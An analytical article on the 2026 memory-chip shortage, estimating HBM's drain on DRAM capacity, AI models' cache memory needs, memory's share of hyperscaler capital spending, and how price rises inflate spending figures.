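| HBM's share of output | 7% | 9% |

If the factory made no HBM, it would produce 100 units. In 2026 it produces about 15% less, but most of that loss had already occurred by 2025. Increasing the number of wafers used for HBM from 19 to 23 reduces total output by only 3%, and output of everything except HBM by 5%.

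Real factories also expanded and improved their technology. If total DRAM shipments rose by 22%, in line with Micron's forecast for 2026, and HBM's share changed as in the table, shipments of other DRAM would still grow by nearly 20%. The move to HBM slowed the growth of ordinary DRAM supply but didn't reverse it.

The effect should be larger in 2027. In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) gave newer estimates of HBM's share at the three largest makers:

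| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Share of bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Ordinary bits given up per HBM bit | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the other two, which are rounded, but it supports the three-to-one rule and fits Micron's statement that the ratio is rising. Increasing HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% would reduce total output by about 6%, twice the effect of the 2026 change, and output of other DRAM by 10%.

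The reduced Vera Rubin rack has as much DRAM as 6,100 phones. If each bit of HBM counts as three bits of ordinary DRAM, making the rack's memory takes as much factory capacity as making the memory for about 11,000 phones.

### What could reduce the need

Model developers have already made caches much smaller. In the original design, every attention head had its own keys and values. Newer models share them among several heads, compress them, or replace most of the layers that need a growing cache. The table compares cache sizes for a 100,000-token conversation, with two bytes per value.

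| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, if its heads shared nothing | 2.6 million bytes | 262 GB |
| Llama 3 70B, as built | 328,000 bytes | 33 GB |
| MiniMax M3 | 123,000 bytes | 12 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 28,000 bytes | 2.8 GB |
| DeepSeek V4, largest version | 9,900 bytes | 1 GB |

The first row, for Meta's older Llama 3 70B model, follows a calculation in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, both Chinese models from 2026, come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. DeepSeek's figure counts only the part of the cache that keeps growing.

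A model with a smaller cache can still need more memory overall. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 TB. With 100 conversations of 100,000 tokens, K3 would need almost three times as much memory as M3. It would need less than M3 only with more than about 500 such conversations.

Operators can also shrink the cache of an existing model. Storing each value in one byte instead of two cuts the memory almost in half, according to *OneComp* (2026). This would reduce M3's cache from 12.3 GB to about 6 GB, and the vLLM developers planned to add one-byte storage for M3. When many users ask about the same document or code, they can share one copy of that part of the cache.

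A more drastic method is to delete the entries that seem least useful. One test in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) keeps only 128 of about 131,000 tokens. But nobody knows what the user will ask next, so a deleted passage may turn out to matter.

Greater use can cancel out these savings. Nvidia says agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as earlier AI applications. If an operator halves the cache and then serves twice as many conversations, or lets them run twice as long, it needs as much memory as before.

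Hardware makers have responded to the shortage by putting less memory in each machine. Cloud companies and server makers installed smaller memory modules in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that buyers were still moving toward smaller modules in July.

Nvidia's decision to halve the memory in each Vera processor may not reduce total demand for memory. TrendForce estimated that memory makers would supply only about 60% of the low-power DRAM Nvidia wanted for 2027. With half as much in each processor, that would be enough for about 20% more processors than originally planned. Nvidia did intend to ship more of them, and TrendForce warned against interpreting the cut as a fall in demand.

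Nvidia may do the same with HBM. It announced 1 TB for Rubin Ultra, the AI processor due after Rubin, but by August it was testing versions with 192 GB and 256 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. Part of the reduction may come from a simpler design with two main chips instead of four. In June, TrendForce expected Rubin Ultra to have 384 GB. Using eight layers per HBM cube instead of 12 would reduce that to 256 GB. The same change would reduce Rubin's 288 GB to 192 GB.

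Eight-layer cubes would let Nvidia equip 50% more processors using the same total number of DRAM layers. In August, TrendForce expected HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand.

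## How much of the capital spending goes to memory?

The hyperscalers don't report what they spend on memory, so every figure is an outside estimate. For 2026 the estimates run from 30% to 47% of capital spending, and for 2027 from 36% to 68%. If the four hyperscalers spend about $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their October forecasts, then by these estimates $219 billion to $343 billion of it will go to memory.

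### Where the estimates come from

The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In posts from April 2026, it put memory at about 8% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2023 and 2024, 30% in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*, 2026), and 36% in 2027 (Deloitte, *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, 2026).

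In late February, SemiAnalysis first published its view that memory accounted for 30% of all capital spending. Many of its clients doubted the figure, objecting that memory was less than a fifth of the cost of a server's parts. *SemiAnalysis：在英伟达系统中的内存支出占比到2026年底将超过30%*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that the firm in July recalled the dispute.

The brokerage CLSA has higher estimates of memory's share of hyperscalers' capital spending, 35% for 2026 and 48% for 2027, but they are harder to check. Its head of Korea research, Sanjeev Rana, told reporters in Seoul on June 23 that memory made up 52% of the chip industry's revenue, up from 28% ten years earlier. *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck* (Lee, 2026), which covers the briefing, has no figure for memory's share of hyperscalers' budgets.

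TrendForce published the highest estimate on August 25. On October 28, The Business Times' *Memory titans test AI demand while bubble fears transfix markets* gave the newest estimate, a third of big technology companies' data center spending, without naming a source. The Japanese bank MUFG gave the same fraction in May in its *Chart of the Day* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The investor Gavin Baker expected DRAM alone to take 30–40% of data center spending in 2027, according to TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026).

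| Estimate | Date | 2026 | 2027 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | April | 30% | 36% | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
| MUFG | May | About a third | – | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
| CLSA | 2026 | 35% | 48% | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
| Baker (DRAM only) | June | – | 30–40% | Hyperscalers' capital spending |
| TrendForce | August | 47% | 68% | Major cloud companies' capital spending |
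| The Business Times | October | A third | – | Big technology companies' data center spending |

### Why they differ

TrendForce doesn't name the companies in its August estimate, but they are probably the nine it usually tracks. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast that those nine would increase their spending by 79% in 2026, to about $830 billion. By October, TrendForce had raised its forecast to a 106% increase, to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Both forecasts imply that the nine spent about $464 billion in 2025. The August estimate assumes growth of 98%, which would make the 2026 total about $920 billion.

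Including the four Chinese companies doesn't explain why TrendForce's share is so high, because they account for only about a tenth of the spending. Even if they spent their entire budgets on memory, the five American companies would still have to spend 41% of theirs on it for the group's average to be 47%.

Some estimates give memory's share of data center spending, while others give its share of all capital spending. Amazon's warehouses, satellites and other projects make up perhaps a tenth of the four hyperscalers' total, so a third of data center spending is about 30% of all their capital spending. The estimates from The Business Times and SemiAnalysis therefore roughly agree.

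Price forecasts matter more. In April, SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double in 2026. By August, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by about 270% for server DRAM and 235% for enterprise SSDs over the year.

Suppose a hyperscaler plans to spend $100, including $30 on memory, and memory then costs twice as much as planned. The memory bill rises to $60 and total spending to $130, so memory's share becomes 46%, close to TrendForce's figure.

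But the four hyperscalers' budgets didn't grow nearly that much. Their forecasts for 2026 rose from around $645 billion in January to $730 billion in October. If memory was 30% of the January total and the whole increase went to memory, its share would be 38%. To reach 47%, the companies would also have had to move about $65 billion from other spending to memory.

### What counts as spending on memory

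Much of the memory that hyperscalers use comes inside AI processors, and the processor's designer adds a large markup. In July, GF Securities estimated that memory would make up around 29% of the $2.1 million cost of a Vera Rubin rack's parts, or about $610,000, if Nvidia didn't reduce the amount of memory. Bernstein, another research firm, thought the rack could sell for as much as $9.1 million, and the $610,000 would be about 7% of that price. TrendForce reported both firms' estimates.

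An analyst can therefore put memory at 7% of the rack's price by counting only what the memory makers receive, or at 29% by dividing Nvidia's markup among the parts in proportion to their cost. The two figures come from different firms, but the ratio between them is consistent with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so its costs were about a quarter of its revenue, just as 7% is about a quarter of 29%.

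Other purchases carry less of a markup. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that Amazon buys the HBM for its own AI processors directly from memory makers, not through the companies that help design the chips. SemiAnalysis also says that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than hyperscalers do. A hyperscaler can therefore pay very different prices for the same amount of memory, depending on how it buys it.

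HBM made up 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips in late 2025, according to Somala, in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Over the whole year, the four chip designers spent about $32 billion on HBM, while the four hyperscalers' capital spending was about $410 billion. Even if the hyperscalers had bought every one of those chips, HBM would have been less than 8% of their capital spending.

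### An estimate from the servers up

Clients who doubted SemiAnalysis were thinking of AI servers, where memory is a smaller share of the cost because the processors are so expensive. *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, February 2026) estimates that memory makes up 65–70% of the parts cost of a standard server, but only 15–18% for a Vera Rubin AI rack.

Memory's share of spending on AI systems then rose quickly. Deloitte's analysis of high-end racks, based on figures published in May, gives a share of about a quarter. SemiAnalysis expected memory to exceed 30% of spending on Nvidia systems by the end of 2026 and 40% in 2027. *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners* (Castellano, 2026) gives the share two years earlier as 10–15%.

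TrendForce forecasts that AI servers will make up about 75% of the value of all servers in 2026 and 81% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元* (2026). The rough estimate below of memory's share of capital spending uses those weights, with memory at 70% of an ordinary server in both years.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory's share of AI servers | 30% | 40% |
| Memory's share of all servers | 40% | 46% |
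| Share of capital spending, if 65% goes to servers | 26% | 30% |
| Share of capital spending, if 75% goes to servers | 30% | 34% |

The 65% is Alphabet's figure for servers and networking, and the 75% is Microsoft's recent share for short-lived assets. Both include some equipment that isn't servers, which makes the results slightly too high, but memory's share of ordinary servers has probably risen since February. The results are close to SemiAnalysis's 30% and 36% but don't independently support those figures, because the shares for AI servers also come from SemiAnalysis. They still answer the clients' objection, because a modest number of ordinary servers can raise the average a lot.

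### Testing the highest figures

If Alphabet's split were typical, at most 65% of capital spending would go to servers and networking equipment, and that share would include all the memory. The table shows how much of that share would go to memory.

| Estimate | Share of all capital spending | Share of servers and networking |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 30% | 46% |
| CLSA, 2026 | 35% | 54% |
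| TrendForce, 2026 | 47% | 72% |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | 36% | 55% |
| CLSA, 2027 | 48% | 74% |
| TrendForce, 2027 | 68% | 105% |

TrendForce's 2027 figure is impossible with this split, but the split can change because more expensive memory makes servers a larger part of the budget. If the equipment share rose to Microsoft's 75%, memory would account for 63% of equipment spending in 2026 under TrendForce's estimate. In 2027 it would account for 91%, leaving 9% for all the processors, circuit boards and network equipment.

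Nvidia's sales provide another check. According to Chen (2026), in *Chart*, the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers was $48.7 billion. That revenue equaled 26.8% of the operators' spending, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier. In its October quarter, Nvidia took in $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers, or about 26% of spending if PYMNTS's figure of $230.4 billion for five companies is the right comparison.

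The decline doesn't show how much more went to memory, because Nvidia's revenue already includes the HBM in its processors and some of the money may have gone to buildings or other companies' chips. Google and Amazon were preparing to increase production of their own AI processors in the second half of the year, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

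The 26.8 cents does limit how much can be left for memory. Under Alphabet's split, a dollar of capital spending divides like this:

- **Buildings, power and cooling:** 35 cents
- **Nvidia:** about 27 cents
- **All other servers and networking equipment:** about 38 cents

If memory is 30% of Nvidia's costs, and costs are a quarter of its revenue, memory makers receive about 2 of the 27 cents that Nvidia gets from each dollar of capital spending. For memory's share to reach TrendForce's 47%, another 45 cents would have to come from a portion of the spending that totals only 38 cents. Dividing Nvidia's markup among the components of its products raises memory's share to 8 cents, but the remaining 39 cents would still exceed that 38-cent total.

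SemiAnalysis's 30% fits, though not easily. It would take 22–28 of the 38 cents, leaving only 10–16 cents for the hyperscalers' own AI processors, ordinary main processors and other companies' network equipment. Microsoft's split would leave 10 cents more for these.

One weakness of the test is that it applies one company's split and one quarter's Nvidia sales to a whole year. Server DRAM contract prices were still rising steeply in the spring, so memory's share was probably larger in the second half. Even so, 47% for the full year looks too high for the American companies, and about a third looks more likely.

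TrendForce's figure fits the size of the memory market better. Forty-seven percent of $920 billion is $432 billion, so the nine companies would account for 49% of the world memory market in 2026, based on TrendForce's May forecast of $889.3 billion. Their share would be 52% with Gartner's market forecast and 45% with the $961 billion that the research firm DIGITIMES forecast on December 1, in 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元* (2026).

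Such a share is possible, because Micron expects data centers to account for more than half of memory demand. But companies other than these nine also have data centers that need memory. In its October quarter, Nvidia made 44% of its data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers, including AI cloud providers and industrial companies.

### What would have to be true in 2027

TrendForce's August estimate assumes that capital spending rises another 50% in 2027 while memory's share rises to 68%. Applied to the $920 billion for 2026, these forecasts have a surprising result:

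| Nine companies | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $920 billion | $1,380 billion | +50% |
| Memory | $432 billion | $938 billion | +117% |
| Everything else | $488 billion | $442 billion | −9% |

The companies would have to spend less on everything except memory than they did in 2026. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027. If the nine companies' purchases grew at that rate, their non-memory spending per AI server would fall by a third. Buildings and processors would have to become much cheaper, or the companies would have to stop constructing buildings and put the new servers in space they already have.

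In October TrendForce raised its forecast for capital spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would bring the total to just over $1.5 trillion. If memory still made up 47% of spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, spending on everything else would fall by about 3% that year instead of 9%.

TrendForce expects the supply of HBM and server DRAM, measured in bits, to grow by 27% in 2027. If the nine companies' purchases grew at the same rate, the average price they pay per bit would also have to rise by 71% for their memory bill to grow by 117%.

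Some of that increase comes from price rises during 2026. The quarterly forecasts in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) put the fourth-quarter price of server DRAM about 21% above the average for the year. If the price stayed at that level through 2027, the average for 2027 would still be about 21% higher than for 2026.

HBM would have to account for most of the rest. TrendForce expected HBM4 prices to stay flat during 2026 and HBM contract prices to rise by 70–140% in 2027. If HBM prices rose by the full 140% and all other memory prices by 21%, HBM would need to make up about 42% of the companies' 2026 memory bill for the average increase to reach 71%. HBM is only about a fifth of data centers' DRAM by capacity, so it would have to cost nearly three times as much per bit as server DRAM, even before counting SSDs. If HBM prices rose by only 70%, the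 average increase couldn't reach 71%.

Conventional DRAM prices may not stay flat. TrendForce expects them to keep rising until the second half of 2027, so the average for the year could be well over 21% higher. But some long-term agreements limit price increases, and TrendForce expects NAND prices to come under pressure late in the year (*Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight*, 2026).

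The nine companies would also need to buy a much larger share of the world's memory. Their $938 billion would be 73% of the $1.28 trillion market that TrendForce forecast in May. That forecast has probably risen, because according to People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉* (2026), TrendForce in November put 2027 DRAM revenue alone at $1.15 trillion, even after a cut. If NAND flash added $250 billion, the companies' share would be 67%.

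The 68% is very hard to reconcile with TrendForce's other forecasts unless accounting differences explain part of the gap. TrendForce raised its 2027 spending forecast partly because some suppliers demand advance payments before they will guarantee deliveries. If a company counts an advance payment for memory as capital spending in 2027, memory's share rises that year even though the chips may arrive later. TrendForce might also include processor makers' markups in the cost of memory, in which case the nine companies could spend more on memory than memory makers receive from them.

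### Bigger budgets or less memory

TrendForce expects memory's rising share to affect AI hardware in two ways. Nvidia and other suppliers can justify higher prices, so cloud companies may have to raise their budgets to buy as many processors as they planned. Alternatively, they can put less memory in each system.

Memory's share of the budget determines how much a rise in memory prices adds to the total cost. If memory prices rise by 50% and nothing else changes, the same equipment costs 15% more if memory was 30% of the budget, and 23.5% more if it was 47%. A company that kept its budget fixed would have to buy 13% less equipment in the first case and 19% less in the second. To buy the original number of systems on that budget, it would have to cut the memory in each system by a third in either case.

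There are signs of both responses. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 processors to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory. It said in April that Wall Street's forecasts didn't yet include the price increases coming in 2027. TrendForce gave higher server and component prices as its two other reasons for raising its capital spending forecast in October.

Nvidia halved the memory planned for each Vera processor. According to GF Securities, the company prefers memory to be about 20% of a rack's parts cost, and the original design would have reached 29%. Cloud companies have already moved to smaller server memory modules, and TrendForce thinks future AI chips could contain less HBM.

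A more radical option is a chip with one model's parameters built into its circuits. It doesn't have to fetch the parameters from memory, but it still needs somewhere to keep each conversation's cache. Its owner also can't change the model without replacing the chip.

CLSA's Rana doubts that buyers can save much by using less memory. In past shortages, phone and PC makers could reduce memory until supply and demand balanced, he said in June, but doing the same in AI systems would badly hurt performance. Nvidia's cut shows that some reduction is possible, at least in the memory attached to main processors. Cutting HBM is riskier because the operator may need more processors to do the same work.

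## Does the extra spending buy more memory or pay higher prices?

Higher memory prices probably account for about half of the hyperscalers' extra spending in 2026. The rest went to more equipment, more buildings and higher prices for other components. Across the whole memory market, higher prices account for an even larger share of the increase in spending. Memory makers earned over four times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, while the amount of memory they shipped probably grew by no more than a quarter.

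### How much more memory did the makers ship?

The research firm Counterpoint estimated DRAM revenue for July–September 2026 at nearly $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, with bit shipments up about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, as 조 presents them in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*, the average price per bit would have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

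The revenue and shipment figures cover different periods. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* gives the 4% as growth from the second quarter to the third, and Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) also describes it as growth over the quarter. The calculation divides a year's growth in revenue by three months' growth in shipments, so it probably overstates the price increase.

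A better estimate of the price increase requires the growth in shipments over the whole year. Counterpoint forecast that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4*, and Micron expected about 20%. If shipments grew 24%, the average price was 3.8 times as high as a year earlier. It would be 4.5 times as high only if shipments had stayed flat over the three quarters before the 4% rise, but TrendForce found modest growth in the second quarter, as Evertiq reported. The average price was therefore probably closer to four times as high.

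TrendForce's revenue figures lead to almost the same result. It put DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and, according to UDN, $192.6 billion a year later, 4.65 times as much. At the old prices, 24% more DRAM would account for only about $10 billion of the $151 billion increase.

Counterpoint put the average DRAM price at $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Dividing that by 3.8 and 4.5 gives 42–50 cents per gigabit a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* quotes another Counterpoint analyst as saying that prices were once 20–30 cents. That must refer to an earlier low, because if the average had been 30 cents in the third quarter of 2025, the revenue figures would mean that shipments had since fallen by a quarter.

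Micron's forecasts for its own business provide a separate check. In September 2025 it expected revenue of $12.5 billion for the coming quarter and a gross margin of 50.5%, according to Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). For the quarter that ended in August 2026, Micron forecast $50 billion and a margin of about 86%. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of making the products, so the forecasts imply these costs:

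| Quarter | Revenue | Cost of making the products |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | $12.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| June–August 2026 | $50 billion | $7 billion |

Micron's revenue quadrupled, but its production costs rose by only 13%. Newer manufacturing processes usually make each bit cheaper, so output may have grown somewhat more than costs, but it can't have grown nearly as much as revenue.

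### Which kinds of memory became more expensive?

Prices rose much faster for ordinary DRAM than for HBM. Counterpoint found that revenue from DDR, the standard memory in PCs and servers, rose 500% in the year to the third quarter. Revenue from low-power DRAM rose almost 400%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell.

HBM contract prices declined early in 2026, which held back SK hynix's average price, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). HBM revenue must therefore have grown mostly because of larger shipments and the switch to HBM4, which sells for more. A hyperscaler that bought mainly AI processors faced smaller increases in memory prices than one that bought ordinary servers, unless the processor makers raised their own prices.

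For NAND flash, Counterpoint's annual figures do cover the same period. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that revenue grew around 400% and bits grew 14%, which gives an average price about 4.4 times as high as a year earlier. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose 23%, bits 6% and the average price 16%.

The average price can also rise because customers buy more of the expensive products. If a company sells half its memory at $1 a unit and half at $2, and the expensive kind grows to three-quarters of the units sold, the average rises from $1.50 to $1.75, or 17%, though neither price changed. Choi found that SK hynix's average NAND price rose by a little over 20% in the third quarter as its sales shifted toward enterprise SSDs, while the amount it shipped barely changed. The Chinese maker YMTC, which sells little to data centers, shipped 16%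 of the world's NAND by capacity but earned 13% of the revenue. Some of the 4.4-fold rise in the average NAND price therefore reflects a change in what customers bought.

### Contract prices in 2025 and 2026

Contract prices avoid this problem because they follow particular products. The table gives TrendForce's estimates of how much they changed from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | Server DDR5 | Low-power DRAM (LPDDR5X) | HBM4 |
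|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | – | – | – |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | +93–98% | +58–85% | – |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | +53–58% | +80–85% | 0% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% (estimate) | +13–18% (estimate) | +8–13% (estimate) | 0% (estimate) |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | +3–8% (forecast) | 0–5% (forecast) | 0% (forecast) |

The last three columns come from a table that Evertiq carried in August. Multiplying the four server increases gives the rise over 2026:

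- **Low end:** 1.93 × 1.53 × 1.13 × 1.03 = 3.44, or a rise of 244%
- **High end:** 1.98 × 1.58 × 1.18 × 1.08 = 3.99, or a rise of 299%

The midpoints of the ranges give a 270% increase, which matches TrendForce's annual figure. Prices had risen in the second half of 2025, by 64% for server DRAM and about 35% for enterprise SSDs. By the end of 2026, server DRAM would cost about six times as much as in mid-2025. Enterprise SSDs, with their 235% increase in 2026, would cost about 4.5 times as much.

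The cost of a year's memory purchases depends on prices throughout the year, not just in December. A company that bought the same amount of server DRAM in each quarter of 2026 would have paid, on average, about three times the late-2025 price.

Newer forecasts show a larger rise in DRAM prices in the fourth quarter. If server DRAM prices rose by the 10–15% now expected for conventional DRAM, instead of the 3–8% forecast in August, the increase for the year would be about 295%. Price limits in some long-term agreements make a rise that large less likely.

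By contrast, forecasts for NAND price increases shrank. In October, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise 15–20%, with enterprise SSDs the only type of memory whose price increases would accelerate, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Its later review of third-quarter NAND sales predicted only a slight rise in the average selling price, according to 聯合新聞網's *最新記憶體產業研究！全產品漲價助攻 Kioxia重回全球排名第三*. TechRadar noted that one benchmark NAND chip stayed at $30.61 in October after 21 months of increases, while a common PC DRAM chip rose 5.8% to a record $27.50.

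Contract prices can also overstate what memory makers receive in a given quarter. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) has TrendForce's figures for each large maker:

| Maker | Revenue | Average price | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | +43% | About +40% | Up by a few percent |
| SK hynix | +25% | About +25% | Up by a few percent |
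| Micron | +12% | About +17% | Down about 4% |

All three makers' average prices rose by less than the 45–50% increase in conventional contract prices. Micron had agreed its prices earlier than the Korean companies, before the steepest increases. When prices are rising, customers who signed early keep paying the old price for a while, so the makers' average prices catch up later. SK hynix sold more HBM, whose price changes less.

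### What the hyperscalers said about memory costs

In these statements about calendar 2026, three of the four companies mentioned component costs:

| Company | Month | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July | $20 billion increase, to $220 billion | Higher memory costs |
| Microsoft | April | $25 billion of a $190 billion budget | Higher prices for memory and other components |
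| Meta | April | $10 billion increase at both ends of its range | Mainly component prices, partly data centers for later years |
| Alphabet | April | $5 billion increase at both ends of its range | Investment related to Intersect, the developer it had bought |

Amazon's case is the clearest. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* reported that when Amazon raised its spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, its plan to double its power capacity by the end of 2027 was still on pace. Amazon was therefore paying 10% more for the same construction program. If memory made up 30% of the original forecast and accounted for the entire increase, it cost a third more than Amazon had planned.

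Microsoft's $25 billion is about 13% of its budget. Meta said components were the larger reason for its increase, so they account for between $5 billion and $10 billion of it. Alphabet's April increase was for something else, so not every larger forecast is a sign of memory inflation.

### How much of the increase is price?

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together attributed $50–55 billion to memory and other components. That is only a small part of what higher prices cost the hyperscalers, because companies measure cost overruns against their own plans. Amazon made its plan early in the year, when DRAM prices were already rising steeply, so the plan could have allowed for some of the increase.

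The four hyperscalers' spending will rise by about $320 billion in 2026, from $410 billion to $730 billion. How much of the increase goes to higher memory prices depends on memory's share of the budget and how much prices have risen since 2025.

Forecasts for the world market suggest that the average price of memory roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Counterpoint expected the market to grow to 4.2 times its 2025 size, according to The Korea Times (2026). Dividing that by its forecast of 24% more DRAM puts the 2026 price at 3.4 times the 2025 price, if NAND shipments grew at a similar rate. The same calculation with Gartner's revenue forecast and Micron's forecast of bit shipments gives 3.2 times.

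The table shows how much of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending would pay for price increases since 2025:

| Average memory price, compared with 2025 | If memory is 30% of spending | If memory is a third | If memory is 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | $110 billion | $122 billion | $172 billion |
| Three times as high | $146 billion | $162 billion | $229 billion |
| Four times as high | $164 billion | $183 billion | $257 billion |

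The middle column is the most plausible, since 47% is probably too high for these companies. If memory prices triple, the price increase accounts for $162 billion of the $320 billion rise in spending. Without the price increase, the four companies' spending would grow by 39% instead of 78%.

The hyperscalers' average price increase for memory could differ from the market's. It could be lower because they buy a lot of HBM, whose price rose less, and some have special deals, or higher because they also buy a lot of server DRAM, whose price rose more. The calculation ignores price increases for other equipment, so the real growth in their purchases is probably somewhat below 39%.

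### How higher prices come to look like higher demand

A larger budget normally suggests that a company wants more equipment. When prices rise quickly, it may mean the opposite. Suppose a company plans to buy 10,000 servers at $60,000 each, including $15,000 of memory, for a total of $600 million. If the price of memory doubles, each server costs $75,000. The company could respond in several ways:

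| Response | Budget | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the number of servers | $750 million (+25%) | 10,000 |
| Raise the budget by less | $700 million (+17%) | 9,333 (−7%) |
| Keep the budget | $600 million | 8,000 (−20%) |

In the second case, the company announces record spending while buying fewer servers. An investor who sees only the budget could conclude that the company's demand for memory has grown by 17%.

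That conclusion can push prices up further. Other buyers see the larger budgets, expect a worse shortage and hurry to secure supplies. TrendForce described part of this process in the spring, when cloud companies' willingness to pay more led other customers to accept higher prices to keep their allocations. Memory makers then earn more from each bit, the next generation of servers costs more, and budgets have to rise again.

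The effect is larger if processor makers protect their profit margins. Production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, so if memory added $100 to the cost of a processor, Nvidia would have to raise the price by about $400 to keep the same percentage margin. The hyperscaler would then spend about $400 more per processor, of which the memory maker would receive $100. Nvidia could also absorb the $100 or pass on only that amount.

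Cloud providers can also pass price increases on to their customers. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker, July 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's rental of AI processors among the services that had become more expensive because of memory costs. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter, and some of that growth could come from higher prices rather than more use of computing. However, even a large rise in memory costs may have only a small effect on total cloud revenue.

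Server buyers were stockpiling DRAM in the third quarter so that a missing part wouldn't hold up assembly, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. These purchases leave less memory for everyone else, even though the chips may sit in a warehouse for months. If the buyers later run down their stocks, orders will fall even if they install as many servers as before.

### What still shows real growth?

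Equipment shipments and power capacity are better measures of how much the companies are buying than spending totals, because memory prices don't directly change them. In August, TrendForce forecast that AI server shipments would grow by nearly 31% in 2026. Amazon plans to double its power capacity in two years, or about 41% a year. Both rates are far below the 78% growth in the four companies' spending and close to the 39% that remains after removing memory inflation.

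The match is approximate because TrendForce counts servers bought by every company in the world, and an AI server in 2026 can do much more than one from 2025. Amazon's measure also includes data centers it hasn't yet filled with equipment.

Server counts also don't determine how much memory companies buy, because of the move to smaller memory modules. Counterpoint found that large technology companies were using smaller modules to get servers running sooner and planned to add memory later. A company that installed 31% more servers with 25% less DRAM in each would use about 2% less DRAM overall (1.31 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98). If it later added memory to those servers, its memory purchases would rise without any new servers.

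The growth in storage is easier to see. TrendForce expects demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, to rise by more than 80% in 2026. Micron's third-quarter revenue from data center SSDs was more than ten times its level a year earlier. Enterprise SSD prices rose to at most about 4.5 times their mid-2025 level, so if Micron's prices followed the market, it shipped more than twice as much storage to data centers.

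Server memory as a whole also grew in volume. Counterpoint expected servers' share of world memory revenue to rise from 37% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. With the total market 4.2 times as large, server memory revenue would be about 6.3 times its 2025 level. If the average price of server memory rose to between 3.4 and four times its 2025 level, data centers and other server buyers would receive roughly 60–85% more memory than in 2025. The range is rough because it combines DRAM, HBM and NAND, whose prices moved very differently, but a sixfold increase in revenue is hard to explain by price alone.

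## What share of the world's memory chips do data centers take?

Data centers take slightly more than half of the world's memory in 2026 measured in bits, and around 60% of DRAM production measured in wafers. The 70% in the May reports began as a forecast for "high-end" memory chips only. News sites dropped "high-end" as they repeated the number, and some attributed the whole 70% to AI or to the hyperscalers. The four hyperscalers probably account for about a quarter of the world's spending on memory.

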